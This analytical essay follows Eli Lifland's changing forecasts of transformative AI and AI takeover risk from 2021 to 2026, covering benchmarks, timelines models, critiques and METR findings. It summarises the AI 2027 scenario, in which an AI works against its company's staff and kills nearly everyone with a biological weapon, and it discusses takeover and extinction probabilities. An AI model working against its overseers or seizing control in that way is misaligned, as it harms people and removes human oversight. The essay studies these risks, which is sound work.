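One critic replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no big claims. On this view, Yudkowsky is a good guide to which ideas deserve attention, even if his probabilities are too extreme. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative. But he argued that people in EA already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

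Lifland's position was close to a compromise between them. He credited Yudkowsky with being far ahead of everyone else and fairly right about the general shape of the problem. But his own estimate was far below Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky's mistakes would affect it less. They could still affect it indirectly, because Lifland gave weight to the opinions of people in the same community, and Garfinkel worried about chains of deference, in which people trust others who had themselves trusted Yudkowsky.

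### Whether the future is worth saving

Lifland's last open question was whether humanity's future will be good. He guessed that its expected value was positive but found this fairly unclear. The question matters most to longtermists, who think improving the long-run future is a central moral priority. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction may do less good than it seems, or even harm. Lifland noted that someone who expected such a future might still work on AI but focus more on preventing suffering.

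Doubts about the future's value fit Lifland's own test badly, because they affect the benefit of safety work and not the likelihood of catastrophe. That benefit is roughly the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who halves their estimate of the future's value should also halve the long-term benefit they expect from the work, but should not change their estimate of the probability that AI takes over.

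Such doubts could still affect the probability in one way. A person has to judge what humanity's prospects are worth before deciding whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's final step is to estimate the probability that it would, which both he and Lifland put at 95%. If Lifland had thought that a future controlled by AI had an even chance of being about as good as one controlled by people, he might have put this probability at 50%. His estimate for 2100 would then have fallen from 35% to about 18%, even though he would have expected AI to do the same things.

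## How Lifland's forecasts moved from 2021 to 2026

By July 2022, Lifland's median for TAI had moved from about 2060 to around 2050. In a reply to a reader that month, he attributed the change to AI's results on a maths test called MATH, "reflections on my hesitations against short-ish timelines", and the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected TAI much sooner.

### The maths test

MATH is a set of maths problems on which most people would score below 50%. In August 2021 the best AI score was 6.9%. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest on Hypermind to predict the best score by 30 June 2022, and the crowd's central forecast was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, from a result that came out on the last day. The crowd also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, but AI reached about 68%. But AI improved a little less than expected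 at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it.

Lifland's own MATH forecast was further off than the crowd's. Hypermind limited how widely he could spread his probabilities, but he was 90% sure that without the limit he would still have given such a high score less than a 5% chance. Samotsvety separately forecast only about a one in four chance that AI would beat 50.3% by 2026.

Lifland thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 made language models popular. He had also paid too little attention to how fast AI had mastered earlier language tests. He moved his median forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

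It is hard to say how much a maths test should change a forecast of TAI. Lifland adjusted his median according to how surprised he felt, a method he called brittle. He had set his old median by starting from Cotra's report and moving the date later, because AI might run short of data or hit problems nobody had thought of. The MATH result suggested that he had moved it too far, and he concluded that he should trust his scepticism a little less.

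The reader thought Lifland should go further, because if AI kept beating the forecasts, forecasters should expect it to beat the next ones too. Lifland didn't want to rely on so few results, and an earlier analysis of Metaculus had found only weak evidence about whether its users expected too much or too little of AI. Still, a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately. Lifland's median had moved another 19 years earlier by April 2025, which supports the reader's argument.

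### The medians and their causes

Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland listed his past medians and explained each change as well as he could remember.

| Date of forecast | Median | Lifland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He roughly agreed with Karnofsky, and assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates |
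| July 2022 | 2050 | MATH and MMLU, his reflections on his hesitations, and Kokotajlo's work |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revised timelines |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of a new timelines model, and high AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
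| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", probably a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a replacement model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The replacement model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than he expected |

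The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are about TAI, while the later ones are about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI could exist for some time before it transformed the world, so part of the move to earlier dates could come from the change of milestone.

The largest change, from 2050 to 2038, is also one of the least well explained. Lifland kept no record of his reasons, so nobody can check whether they were good. In mid-2024 his date moved earlier partly because he was spending time around people in AI safety. This is uncomfortable because in 2021 he had discounted their views, thinking they leaned towards early dates. He may have learned something from them, but the change is also what we would expect if Sempere is right to worry about social pressure.

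Lifland and Kokotajlo also influenced each other. Kokotajlo's work helped shorten Lifland's timelines in 2022. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurkovic. So when their forecasts move in the same direction, that is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

### Why AI 2027 has an earlier date than Lifland's median

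The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding, and China steals the company's best model. AI then improves itself so quickly that it reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control.

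Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and later specialised in the forecasts behind the story. The story's 2027 date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but moving the story by even a year would have required a lot of rewriting. Most of the authors still considered 2027 close to the most likely year.

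The most likely year can come well before the median because AI can't arrive before today but could take many decades. On a lognormal curve, the peak comes at the median waiting time multiplied by *e*^(−σ²), where σ is the spread. With a median wait of six years from April 2025 and σ = 1, the peak comes after about 2.2 years (6 × 0.37). A person could have a median of 2031 and still call mid-2027 the most likely time. This curve is only an illustration, but Lifland's forecast would need to have roughly the same shape.

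### The 2025 critique and the value of doubt

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* relied heavily on "time horizons" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a coding task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Lifland and his colleagues extended the trend in time horizons to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could take over the programming work at an AI company. He told AXRP that he put 45% on steady exponential growth, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth.

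In the faster version, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. This date depends heavily on the percentage, which nobody can measure well. If each doubling takes only 1% less time, the total is 450 months, or more than 37 years.

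In 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of the model, and this curve was one of its main targets. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They still disagreed with titotal about whether the model's conclusions held and whether it had been reasonable to publish something so unpolished. They maintained that superhuman coders were a serious possibility by 2027.

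Lifland defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, and its time horizon will then be infinite. He also thinks that a system able to do a 100-year task would need few new skills for a 500-year one. If he is right, growth must speed up at some point, but the argument doesn't establish when. He acknowledged to AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how long a time horizon full coding automation requires.

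Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 medians from the model's two versions, because he thought the model might be mistaken or leave something out. In an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, he compared his 2030 median with a model output of December 2028, probably from the slower version. He thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had added the extra time.

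This puts a number of years on the 2022 post's vague worry about prediction. Lifland did something similar in January 2026 with the replacement model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025. He put Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did. Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But he put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip research and the wider economy.

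### Newspapers and the scenario's first grades

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its predictions. A headline in the Guardian read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that articles had wrongly implied it was once confident about 2027. Some had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new date based on a median, which made the change look much larger than it was. Some had also attributed a forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings.

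The team did move its dates later, though. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median would give a delay of about eight years, more than twice the actual change in his view.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's dated predictions. They estimated that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Other ways of averaging the pace gave between 58% and 84%. They raised the pace estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

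Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and accuracy varied widely around the average. A critic pointed out that the overall figure in the February results depended mostly on measures such as test scores and data centres, and put AI's contribution to the speed of research at only about 17% of the predicted level. AI companies' revenue was much closer to the prediction and later exceeded it. By August, the team's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. There was also little sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

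### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported in April 2026 that Lifland had moved his median for Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, which he now estimated were doubling every 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

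Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then added two ways to predict Automated Coder without time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it would arrive in mid-2029.

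The current speedup from AI was also uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the staff surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. Lifland looked at the simple model's results before he set his own numbers, and the team disclosed this as a possible source of bias.

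Lifland's median for Automated Coder was now January 2030. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. He still added time for mistakes in the model, but less than in 2025, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of data could slow progress.

In August, the team clarified that its forecasts would from then on assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. Its members had not previously agreed on whether to allow for a government slowdown. Someone who expects regulation to delay AI would therefore expect later dates than these, even if they accept the rest of the forecast.

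### The November forecast

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had given less than even odds that AI would automate coding by then, and coding is only part of a researcher's job.

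The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the tests' difficulty. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speedup came from AI.

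If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The *AI 2027* scenario reached that level only around April 2027. Research assistance, the scenario's weak point in February, now seemed to be five months ahead of schedule. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance.

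Lifland and his colleagues tried several methods to turn this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
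| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the hardest to trust because it comes from the few simulations that matched an observation that was very unlikely under the model, and the authors couldn't yet explain why the model had been wrong. The other methods don't depend on those simulations and still give much earlier dates than Lifland's August forecast.

Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report because it might help other companies speed up their research. Outsiders can check that test scores rose faster, but they have much less evidence about how much of the increase AI caused. Lifland's largest change of mind since 2024 therefore depends partly on deferring to METR.

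In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that people should expect AI sooner, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. Lifland's reader had made much the same point about MATH in 2022.

Tadepalli (2026) raised a more basic objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, but an AI that excels at that research might still lack the data it needs to excel at other work. METR's findings therefore give someone who expected progress to stall there no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic's researchers were getting more done because they had more computing power for experiments, which would mean that AI contributed less to the increase. The first objection applies mainly to the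 TED-AI forecast, while the second also weakens the forecast for AI research.

If the November forecast is right, Lifland's extra doubt in 2025 made his prediction worse. That forecast implies a superhuman coder in 2027, because an AI that can replace a whole research team can also do its coding. The model's prediction of December 2028 would then be closer than his prediction of 2030. In August he had thought the extra doubt made his prediction better.

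### What Lifland has said about the danger since 2022

In 2022, Lifland thought shorter timelines should raise his estimate of the risk a bit. In November 2026, he and his co-authors warned that AI companies weren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would put people in an extremely bad position. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

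Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write a happy ending for *AI 2027* in which people got more than a few months to solve alignment, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments and companies to agree to it. In the ending they published, people slow down only briefly and also get lucky.

But he doesn't think that losing control to AI would necessarily mean extinction. In the same interview, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, although nearly everyone dies in the scenario's race ending. Combining this with his 2022 estimate of a 35% chance of takeover by 2100 would put the chance of extinction by that route below 17.5%. The two estimates are four years apart, though, and he now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2022.
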